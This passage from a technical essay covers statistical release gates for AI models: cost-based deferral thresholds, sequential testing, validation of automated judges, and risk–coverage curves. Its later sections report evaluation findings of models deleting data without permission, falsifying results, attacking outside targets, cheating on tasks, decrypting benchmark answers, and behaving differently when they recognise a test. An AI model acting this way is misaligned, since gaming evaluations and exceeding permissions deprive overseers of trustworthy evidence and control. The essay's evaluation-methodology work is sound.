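For the five candidates in the table, the best automatic verdicts cost 1, 3, 9, 6 and 1. If the retailer allows two deferrals, the gate should defer the candidates at p = 0.10 and p = 0.40. If the retailer instead wants its automatic verdicts to cost no more than 2 on average, one deferral isn't enough (the other four average 2.75), but two are (the other three average 1.67). A review price anywhere between 3 and 6 would select the same two. So a team that allows only two deferrals is acting as if a review cost at least 3, whether or not it has ever named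 a price. (The exact optimum may draw lots over a candidate right at the cut-off, which few release teams would want to do.)

Accounts differ on who solved these problems first. Franc and colleagues credit both capped models to Pietraszek's 2005 work. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019), Chow found the best rule for a capped deferral rate in 1957, under some continuity assumptions.

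The limits don't remove the need to know costs. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on abstention with unequal error costs, points out that a cap on deferrals still requires a cost for each of the two kinds of error. To meet a deferral cap, the team only needs the distribution of p over past candidates, which Shekhar and colleagues estimate from cases with unknown outcomes. To meet a cap on selective risk, it needs past candidates whose true status is known.

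More seriously, selective risk leaves out everything that happens after deferral. A gate can meet a strict cap by sending its worst candidates to reviewers who then approve them. With the fallible reviewers in the table, deferring the candidate at p = 0.40 lowers selective risk but raises the total cost from 6 to 14.6. Yu and colleagues avoid this by ranking cases by the expected saving from review, after allowing for reviewers' mistakes, and deferring no more once the saving reaches zero. Under this rule, the retailer would defer only the candidate at p = 0.10 and leave the second review place unused.

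Each further review also saves less than the one before, because the most valuable cases are reviewed first. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) finds diminishing returns in simulations with perfect reviewers. If both errors cost the same, the most valuable cases to review are those nearest p = 0.5. With the retailer's costs, the most valuable case is at p = 0.091.

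### When the costs are guesses

An estimate of the cost of a false release could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the table shows the thresholds for three values of that cost, with the other costs unchanged and the same fallible reviewers as before.

| Cost of a false release | Deferred region, perfect reviewers | Deferred region, fallible reviewers | Single threshold without review |
|---|---|---|---|
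| 10 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.375 to 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.02 to 0.80 | 0.042 to 0.18 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 to 0.80 | 0.0043 to 0.023 | 0.0099 |

Changing the cost of a false release moves only the release threshold if reviewers are perfect, but moves both thresholds if they are fallible. With fallible reviewers, the thresholds move so far that the ranges of p deferred to review at costs of 10, 100, and 1,000 don't overlap. A candidate at p = 0.10 is released without review at a cost of 10, sent to reviewers at 100, and withheld without review at 1,000.

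Underestimating the cost of releasing an unacceptable candidate is usually a worse mistake than overestimating it. Suppose the true cost is 1,000 and the team uses 100. At p = 0.15 the gate defers, and because reviewers miss 30% of unacceptable candidates, the average cost is about 48, compared with 8.5 for blocking. If the true cost is instead 100 and the team uses 1,000, the gate blocks at p = 0.03, at an average cost of 9.7, when releasing would have cost 3. This favors a high estimate, though a team whose candidates mostly have a low p will make the smaller mistake much more often.

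The pattern also appears outside release gates. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), the best cut-off on a robot's uncertainty score fell from 1.0, where the robot never defers, to 0.236 as the cost of an error rose from half to 20 times the cost of a deferral. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that designers should make it adjustable as the stakes change.

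Choosing a threshold directly, without estimating any costs, is probably worse. De Rooij and colleagues report that most physicians said they would not treat for tuberculosis at a probability below 20% to 50%, whereas calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%. In a study of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the intuitive threshold was 25%, but the calculated one was 2.9% with the participants' own estimates of the harms and 5.9% with estimates from the literature. The gap therefore seems to arise when people combine the harms into a threshold. Some of it may reflect a real value judgement, since many clinicians consider it worse to cause a death by needless treatment than to allow one by withholding treatment. A release team could be biased in either direction, so it should write down its costs, calculate the thresholds, and argue about the costs if the result looks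 wrong.

A team can also work backwards from its existing thresholds to the costs they imply. The statistical part of the gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe estimates the probability that a candidate is worse than the current version by more than 3 percentage points. By default, it sends the candidate to manual review at a probability of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.8. With perfect reviewers, these thresholds are optimal only if a false release costs twice as much as a review and a false block costs five times as much as a review. Even with fallible reviewers, they are optimal only if a false block costs at least as much as a false release, because the single threshold B / (R + B) always lies inside the deferred region, which here starts at 0.5.

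That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own reasoning, in which an unnecessary review takes some consultant time and a missed regression causes a production incident. The defaults may still be reasonable for small regressions, and other checks in the gate block privacy leaks and similar faults outright. But a team should recalculate the defaults before using them for more serious faults.

If the costs are still disputed, the team can run the calculation across the plausible range of costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends judging classifiers over a range of thresholds for a similar reason. Many candidates will get the same verdict across the range. For the others, whoever is responsible for the release should decide which costs to use, ideally before the test results come in.

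### When a few disasters make up most of the cost

The figure of 100 is an average over all possible false releases, and past incidents may be a poor guide to it. Suppose 99 out of 100 false releases cost 10 and one costs 9,010, so the average is 100. A team that has seen 20 false releases has an 82% chance of having seen no expensive ones. In that case, it would estimate the cost at 10 and, with perfect reviewers, set its release threshold at 0.20 instead of 0.02.

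Losses from software failures can be at least this uneven. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examines attacks on blockchain-based financial software and finds that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses in its data. It also fits a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. If losses follow such a law, their variance is infinite, and under one common definition of the exponent, their average is infinite too. The concentration of losses doesn't depend on this fit, which is questionable because the paper treats a very small p-value as confirmation of the power law. In an ordinary goodness-of-fit test, a very small p-value would count against it.

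It is less clear whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, incidents seem to be getting rarer per unit of use while the largest possible losses grow. The study warns that rare, severe events could come to account for most of the expected loss. There is hardly any record of catastrophic losses to average. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that even a basic model of such losses requires someone to first specify the distribution of losses from an event.

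A large enough estimate of R pushes the release threshold so close to zero that the gate can never release. This is right for catastrophic risks, since a person should approve those releases anyway. For ordinary releases, the team can estimate the rare disaster separately and add its probability times its cost to the average cost of past incidents. The estimate will be rough, but leaving it out treats the disaster's cost as zero.

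### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

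The same bias does more damage at the release threshold than at the block threshold. Suppose the retailer's gate always underestimates p by 0.03, and reviewers are perfect. A candidate with an estimated p just below 0.02 has a true p near 0.05, so releasing it costs about 5 when a review would have cost 2. A candidate with an estimated p just below 0.80 has a true p near 0.83, so reviewing it costs 2 when blocking it would have cost about 1.7. A team with limited time should therefore check its low probability estimates first.

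Unfortunately, data are scarcest here. In the river study, the learned estimate of error ranked cases slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but using it cost 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule applied to that confidence. The threshold for trusting a "safe" prediction was an error probability of 0.01, and the researchers had only 1,195 examples for learning such small probabilities.

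When the researchers moved the classifier to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but Chow's rule, which relies on plain confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of days to a reviewer. A release gate could also defer too rarely on a new type of model.

Treating related tests as independent also makes p too extreme. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) models a gate that requires a candidate to pass a certain number of correlated tests. In an illustrative calculation, misjudging the correlation by a factor of two changed the outcome more than changing the required number of passes by one.

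The available tests may not be able to bring even a well-calibrated p below the release threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how far a run of harmless answers should shift the odds. Suppose the retailer starts with a 10% probability that a candidate is unacceptable. An unacceptable candidate gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000. By Kaur's formula, 520 harmless answers in a row lower p only to about 8%, and reaching 2% would take about 3,400. If both harm rates were ten times higher, 520 harmless answers would bring p below 1%. When harms are rare, a low release threshold will therefore send nearly every candidate to reviewers unless the team runs much larger or more discriminating tests.

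### Language models that decide when to escalate

A team might skip the calculation and let a language model read the test record and decide whether to call a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju) tests how eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, make this kind of choice on tasks based on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth set of tasks, on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a check on the main results.

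Each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model and the hint's accuracy. The language model first made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. By varying the hint's accuracy, the researchers found the level at which each language model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. A model with a threshold of 80% tends to escalate when its prediction is less than 80% likely to be right.

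The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which on the fitted line would escalate more than half the time even when certain to be right. GPT-5-nano, in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. By Chow's rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost 11 times as much. Neither threshold was wrong, since the basic prompt didn't mention costs, but a team that replaced one model with the other would change its deferral policy without deciding to. Size didn't predict the threshold, and larger models had higher thresholds than smaller ones in some families and lower thresholds in others.

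The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. When the researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate from its escalation rate, 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition showed overconfidence. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one set of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 on one set of Wikipedia comments.

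The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They scored how often each model made the lower-cost choice, with and without extra reasoning before the answer.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
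| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B until it was also allowed to reason, and training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned it on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It then chose the option with the lower expected cost in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

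Most of this success depended on the hint. Without it, the trained model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in otherwise correct arithmetic. Its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. Training taught it to apply Chow's rule, which takes one line of code, but not to estimate its own accuracy. These models are older and mostly small, and newer ones may do better. For a release gate, it still seems safer to compute the thresholds outside the model and use the model, if at all, as one source of evidence about p.

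## Telling inconclusive evidence from bad evidence

Before a gate can use its thresholds, it has to turn test results into a probability, or at least a range of plausible values. If the range is wide because the team ran too few tests, the gate can usually run more. More tests don't help if the tests are misleading, for example because the automated judge can't recognise a bad answer. In that case, the gate should refer the decision to a person, even if the range is narrow.

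### From a count to an interval

Suppose the retailer will accept a candidate that gives harmful answers to at most 1% of requests. The gate runs 300 tests and finds no harmful answers. A candidate with a true rate of exactly 1% would do this well 0.99^300 of the time, or 4.9%, and a worse candidate would do so less often. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. (The one-sided upper bound is 0.99%.)

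Now suppose that 2 of the 300 answers are harmful. The observed rate of 0.67% is still below the retailer's limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.08% to 2.4%, so the candidate's true rate could be far below the limit or more than double it.

An interval-based gate releases a candidate if the whole interval is below the limit, blocks it if the whole interval is above, and otherwise treats the result as inconclusive. With a one-sided 95% bound in each direction, 300 tests justify a release only if there are no harmful answers and a block only if there are seven or more. Even a candidate with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving no harmful answers in 300 tests.

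The gate needs a probability to compare with thresholds based on costs. The usual way to calculate it is with the beta-binomial model. The team describes its initial beliefs about the harm rate with a beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 100% whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. After h harmful answers in n tests, the parameters become a + h and b + n − h. If a and b both start at 1, every rate is equally likely at first. In that case, 2 harmful answers in 300 tests give a 42% probability that the true rate is above 1%.

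That starting point is very pessimistic about rare harms, even though it looks neutral, because it gives the candidate a 99% chance of breaking the limit before any testing. Suppose the retailer instead starts from a record of similar candidates with an average harm rate of 0.5% (a = 1, b = 199). The same results then give a 12% probability that the candidate breaks the limit. With the retailer's thresholds for fallible reviewers, 0.042 and 0.18, the gate would block the candidate in the first case and defer to reviewers in the second. The team should therefore choose its starting beliefs before it sees the results.

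Both calculations require the number of tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who say the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model, omits this number for an internal hallucination benchmark.

### When to keep testing

A gate that keeps testing until the result looks good will release too many bad candidates. After 2 harmful answers in 300, it could run more tests, and if the next 328 answers are all harmless, the upper bound falls just below 1%. But if the gate checks after 300, 473 and 628 tests, the points at which zero, one and two harmful answers become tolerable, a candidate with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 9% chance of release instead of the intended 5%. Every further check increases that chance.

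The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The team picks a rate of harmful answers that is clearly acceptable, say 0.5%, and one that is clearly unacceptable, say 2%. After each test, the gate updates a ratio, which starts at 1 and measures how much more likely the results so far would be at 2% than at 0.5%. A harmful answer multiplies the ratio by 0.02/0.005, or 4. A harmless answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985.

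The team also chooses two error rates: α, the chance of blocking a candidate whose true rate is 0.5%, and β, the chance of releasing one whose true rate is 2%. The gate then follows this rule:

- Block when the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α.
- Release when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α).
- Otherwise, run another test.

If both error rates are 5%, the gate blocks a candidate when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 and releases it when the ratio falls to 1/19. A candidate with no harmful answers is released after 194 tests, and each harmful answer adds about 91 harmless ones to that requirement. After 2 harmful answers in 300 tests, the ratio is 0.17, so testing continues, and the gate releases the candidate if the next 79 answers are harmless. If the team lowers β, the rate of releasing bad candidates, to 1%, a candidate with no harmful answers needs 300 tests to be released.

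This takes about 320 tests on average for a candidate at 0.5% and 210 for one at 2%, by Wald's approximations. A fixed sample with the same error rates would need more than 500 tests. Candidates close to 1% take longest, about 400 tests on average and sometimes many more, so the team needs to set a maximum. A candidate that reaches it should go to a reviewer, because the remaining question is mostly whether a rate near the limit is acceptable for this particular use, and more tests would not answer that.

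Wald's rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the harm rate stays the same from one test to the next. So the gate should run the tests in random order, or it may release a candidate after 194 easy ones. Asking the same 300 questions ten times gives less evidence than asking 3,000 different questions, because the repeated answers aren't independent. If the developers retrain the model between batches, it is a new candidate and the gate should restart the count.

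### Go, consider and no-go

Drug developers face a similar choice when they decide, after a small early trial, whether to test a treatment in a larger one. *Adaptive Biomarker‐Based Design for Early Phase Clinical Trials* describes a three-outcome rule based on the beta-binomial model. The rule compares the treatment's response rate with the lowest rate worth pursuing and a higher target rate. The decision is "go" if the response rate is sufficiently likely to be above the lower value, "no-go" if it is sufficiently unlikely to be above the target, and "consider" otherwise.

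The retailer could use its 1% limit as the minimum standard and 0.5% as the target. The gate would release a candidate that is at least 95% likely to meet the limit and block one that is at most 5% likely to meet the target. With the trial's starting parameters (a and b both 0.5), 2 harmful answers in 300 give about a 70% probability of meeting the limit and 30% of meeting the target, so the verdict is "consider". The gate would release at zero harmful answers and block at four or more, whereas the interval rule blocked only at seven. It blocks sooner because the candidate only has to be very unlikely to meet the target, even if it hasn't been shown to break the limit. Reviewers would therefore spend less time on mediocre candidates.

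Partway through the trial, the researchers also calculate the probability that the finished trial will meet the criterion for success. To be released under the interval rule after 628 tests, the retailer's candidate would need to give 328 more harmless answers in a row, which has a probability of about 16%. If tests are expensive, it may be better to send the candidate back to its developers now.

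A middle verdict can also come with conditions. In *A Smartphone App to Support Adherence to Inhaled Corticosteroids*, an amber result means the study can continue only after people review the criteria it partly missed and agree on changes. A conditional verdict like this is more useful to a reviewer than a bare request to approve or refuse.

These rules still need sensible thresholds. The drug team in *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* first planned to continue only if at least 8 of 40 patients responded. It then simulated the project's expected value at a range of thresholds and found that 8 was probably too cautious. A release team can test its own thresholds by simulating candidates of known quality and counting how often the gate reaches each verdict.

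### Comparing a candidate with the current version

Zeloni and colleagues describe the AGO AI Quality Gate, which combines a statistical rule of this kind with checks on individual answers. An Italian consultancy uses it for systems that use a client's documents to answer questions. Its four verdicts are promote (release), manual review, block and not evaluable.

A critical failure in a single case, such as a missing source document, blocks the whole candidate. Otherwise, the gate does not release a candidate if any case has no measurements. It sends the candidate to manual review if only some cases lack them, and returns "not evaluable" if all do.

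The statistical part compares the candidate with the version in use. It divides the cases into categories, estimates a pass rate for each with the beta-binomial model and takes a weighted average. By default, the weights are each category's share of the test cases, so a test set with many critical cases gives them more weight than they have in real use. The gate then calculates the regression risk:

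ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data)

Here p_A is the current version's pass rate, p_B is the candidate's, and δ is the smallest decline that matters, 3 percentage points by default. The gate draws random values from both estimates and calculates ρ, the fraction of draws in which the candidate is worse by more than δ. The default thresholds for ρ are 0.5 for review and 0.8 for a block. A low ρ can't override a block from the individual checks.

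This rule takes the number of test cases into account, unlike the one the retailer borrowed from Maiorano. Suppose the current version passes 90% of cases and the candidate passes 84%. If each version ran on 100 cases in a single category, ρ is about 0.73 and the candidate goes to review. With 400 cases each, ρ is about 0.89 and the gate blocks the candidate.

Zeloni and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic pass and fail results for a current version with an average pass rate of 86.5% and for candidates 5 points worse, equally good or 5 points better. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times at each of five test-set sizes, from 20 to 200 cases. For comparison, a naive gate released any candidate whose observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the current version's. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest test sets, with a stricter review threshold of 0.40.

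| True change | Cases | Naive gate releases | AGO releases | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

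Across all five sizes, AGO released 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse candidates, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the naive gate. However, it also blocked or sent to review 23.8% to 48.6% of the unchanged candidates, which created extra work on harmless updates.

The improvement came entirely from the stricter threshold. With the default of 0.50, AGO released 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse candidates, which at some sizes was no better than the naive gate. This is expected, because ρ falls below 0.5 roughly when the observed decline is less than 3 points, which is the naive gate's rule.

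Both gates do badly mainly because the test sets are small. The worse candidates exceed the permitted decline by only 2 points, but with 200 cases, the measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. By a rough calculation from the simulated pass rates, AGO would need about 1,300 cases for each version to release only 5% of these candidates.

The value of the review verdict also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they approve 30% of the worse candidates they see, as in the retailer's example, about 35% of all worse candidates are released with 200 cases. A naive gate that blocked everything it didn't release would release 29%. AGO would still do better on unchanged candidates. If reviewers wrongly block 10% of those they see, about 95% are released, compared with 82% under the naive gate.

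The simulation leaves out missing data and judge errors, so it measures only how well the gate handles chance. It also treats the two runs as independent, although both versions answer the same questions. This overestimates the noise and pulls ρ towards 0.5, which means more reviews but fewer blocks. Zeloni and colleagues consider the assumption cautious because they expect it to produce more of both.

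Comparing the versions case by case would use the data better. Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 84% on 100 cases. If the candidate fails six cases that the old version passed and fixes none, six results have changed, all for the worse. With two equally good versions, six changes would all be for the worse about 1.6% of the time. If the candidate instead breaks 15 cases and fixes nine, the pass rate falls by the same amount, but chance would produce a split at least this bad about 15% of the time. The paper lists this paired comparison as future work.

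### Validating the automated judge

All these calculations assume the marks are right. Suppose an automated judge recognises only half of all harmful answers. A clean run of 300 then shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. If the team knows the judge's miss rate, it can compensate by running 598 tests. If it doesn't, extra tests only produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. False alarms can also make a candidate look worse than it is. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag about three in 300 even if the candidate gives no harmful answers.

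Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two judges could detect answers that their source documents didn't support, using 1,200 examples from RAGBench, a public set of answers based on supplied documents. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, reached 0.603, and GPT-4o reached 0.783. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably do better.

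GPT-4o's results also varied widely by subject, from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts. At the gate's fixed pass mark, its verdicts on one set of questions about electronics manuals were almost unrelated to the correct labels. A good average on a public benchmark therefore says little about how the judge will do on a particular company's documents. (Language models produced the benchmark's labels, with human annotations as a check, so the labels contain some errors too.)

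The cheap judge's weakness didn't show in the form of its output. Every reply was in the correct format, with a score in the permitted range and a plausible explanation. Format checks are still worth having because they catch a judge that has crashed or returned nonsense, but a judge can pass every one of them while nearly guessing at the quality of the answers. Changing the pass mark didn't help, because the cheap judge gave good and bad answers similar scores.

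The remedy is to compare the judge's labels with human labels before the gate relies on it. The AGO procedure requires at least 30 human-labelled examples for a first check and 100 or more for real decisions. Two people label each example independently, then settle their disagreements. How often they agreed before settling them shows how much agreement to expect from a judge. The set must include borderline examples, and at least 30% of it must belong to the rarer class. Without that minimum, if only 1% of the answers were harmful, a judge that approved everything would agree with the human labels 99% of the time.

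Even 100 examples leave much doubt about a judge's accuracy. If 30 of them are harmful and the judge catches 27, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. In an early pilot with 300 examples, the cheap judge's interval for AUROC ran from 0.495 to 0.631, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The AGO procedure therefore lets a judge block candidates only if the lower end of its interval is high enough and the interval is narrow enough. Until then, a poor mark can only send a case to review. The team must repeat the validation whenever it changes the judge's model, instructions or pass mark.

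### Missing results and unrealistic tests

Missing results can bias the measured rate unless they are missing at random, and often they aren't. Suppose 10 of the retailer's 300 tests time out and the other 290 answers are harmless. If the missing answers were all harmful, the rate of harmful answers would be 3.3%, well above the limit. If the same 10 tests time out again on a rerun, someone has to find out why. They may involve the longest conversations, in which case adding hundreds of short ones won't show how the candidate handles long ones.

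A test set can also be complete but unlike real use. To reduce this gap, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was 0.063%, with a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 0.09%. The difference between the two models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

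Running more tasks wouldn't resolve the remaining doubts. The monitor may have missed some misbehaviour. The simulation was good but not perfect. A judge shown a replay and the original mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfectly realistic. OpenAI's employees also use the model differently from its customers, so the company treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use. A gate for public release could use the comparison between the two models, but it shouldn't treat 0.063% as the rate customers will experience.

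### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has noticed that its actions have no real consequences. Since the bias can go either way, the gate can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed safety margin.

A model can also invalidate a test of ability by recognizing it. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

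Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The interval for Astra's rate is narrow, about 0.10% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because Astra recognised possible tests so often and the evaluation was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo had earlier found that it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6, partly for the same reason.

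The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite problem. In its simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the tests overstate the danger.

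Later models seem to recognise tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra among the main findings of OpenAI's November system card. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

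A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, but such a signal may have no effect on what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

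One way to measure the effect is to run the same test with and without a hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. But a gate with a 10% limit would have blocked Fable 5.2 without the line and might have released it with the line. A large gap is a good reason to defer. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, since a model may recognise the test in both versions.

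Another option is to discard the affected results. OpenAI suggests that a test in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored can be treated much like one whose answers were in the training data. If the retailer's candidate gave 300 harmless answers but mentioned a test in 41% of them, 177 would remain, and the upper bound would rise from 0.99% to 1.7%. Running more tests would lower the bound again, but the remaining answers may include some where the model recognised the test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, so the absence of such a mention is less reassuring.

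### Deciding what to ask the reviewer

The gate should check whether the test is sound before using its interval, because a large but misleading test produces a narrow interval and looks conclusive. It should check that the results are complete, that the judge has a current validation on similar material, and that hints about testing don't change the candidate's behaviour much. If they all pass, the gate should use the interval to decide whether to release, block or keep testing. If one fails, it should tell the reviewer which one, since "the judge has not been validated on legal questions" calls for different work from "the model noticed the test in 120 conversations".

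A reviewer can label a sample of answers, read the model's reasoning or ask for a more realistic test. Sometimes none of this settles the question, and the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give the remaining doubt. In September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A gate that uses only test scores would have had no basis for that change.

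## Measuring a gate with risk–coverage curves

Coverage and selective risk describe a gate at one setting of its thresholds. To choose a setting or compare two gates, a team also needs to know how each gate would have performed at other settings. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage across all settings. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats this curve as the full performance profile of a classifier that may abstain.

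### Drawing the curve

The team starts with past candidates whose true status it knows. For each one, it needs the verdict the gate would have given if it couldn't defer, and the gate's confidence in that verdict. If p is the estimated probability that the candidate is unacceptable, the confidence is 1 − p for a release and p for a block. The gate should log both the verdict and the confidence even when it defers. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats the evaluation of classifiers that withhold answers as a missing-data problem, but a team that runs its own gate can record the withheld verdicts.

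The team then sorts the candidates by the gate's confidence in its verdict, highest first, and works down the list. At each step, the team assumes that the gate decides the candidates reached so far and defers the rest. Suppose the retailer has ten such candidates, and the gate was wrong about the 4th, 9th and 10th.

| Rank | Gate's verdict | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors so far as a share of all ten |
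|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

As coverage increases, the curve rises at each error and falls with each correct verdict after it, so it need not rise steadily. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that rejecting more cases usually lowers selective risk, but not always. Here, deferring five candidates instead of two raises selective risk from 12.5% to 20%.

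Gates often give several candidates the same confidence. If the 4th and 5th were tied, their order would be arbitrary, and so would the risk at 40% coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the risk over random orderings of a tied group, which here gives 12.5% instead of 25%. That is reasonable for a summary of the curve, but no threshold can separate tied candidates, so the gate could only go from 30% coverage straight to 50%.

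The curve also treats all errors as equal. The error at rank 4 cost the retailer 10 if it was a false block and 100 if it was a false release. At 80% coverage, the average cost of an automatic verdict is 1.25 in the first case and 12.5 in the second, but the curve is the same. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage and still differ in cost. The curve for a gate with unequal error costs should therefore plot average cost instead of the error rate, with candidates sorted by the expected cost of their best automatic verdict, lowest first.

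### Picking an operating point

An operating point is the point on the curve where the team decides to run the gate. If the team has capped selective risk, this is the highest coverage at which risk stays under the cap. With a cap of 15%, the retailer would choose 80% coverage and put its threshold between the 8th and 9th confidence scores. It should check the whole curve, because stopping at the first breach from the left would give 30% coverage and defer five more candidates than necessary. With a cap of 10%, the highest available coverage is 30%.

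Coverage at a fixed risk is also useful for comparing gates. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it to compare confidence scores for a system that identifies molecules.

The team can instead start from coverage. If reviewers can take two candidates in ten, the team needs the risk at 80% coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage because systems are likely to run at those levels. Even if reviewers could take up to five in ten, the retailer should still defer only two, since risk is lower at 80% coverage than at 50%.

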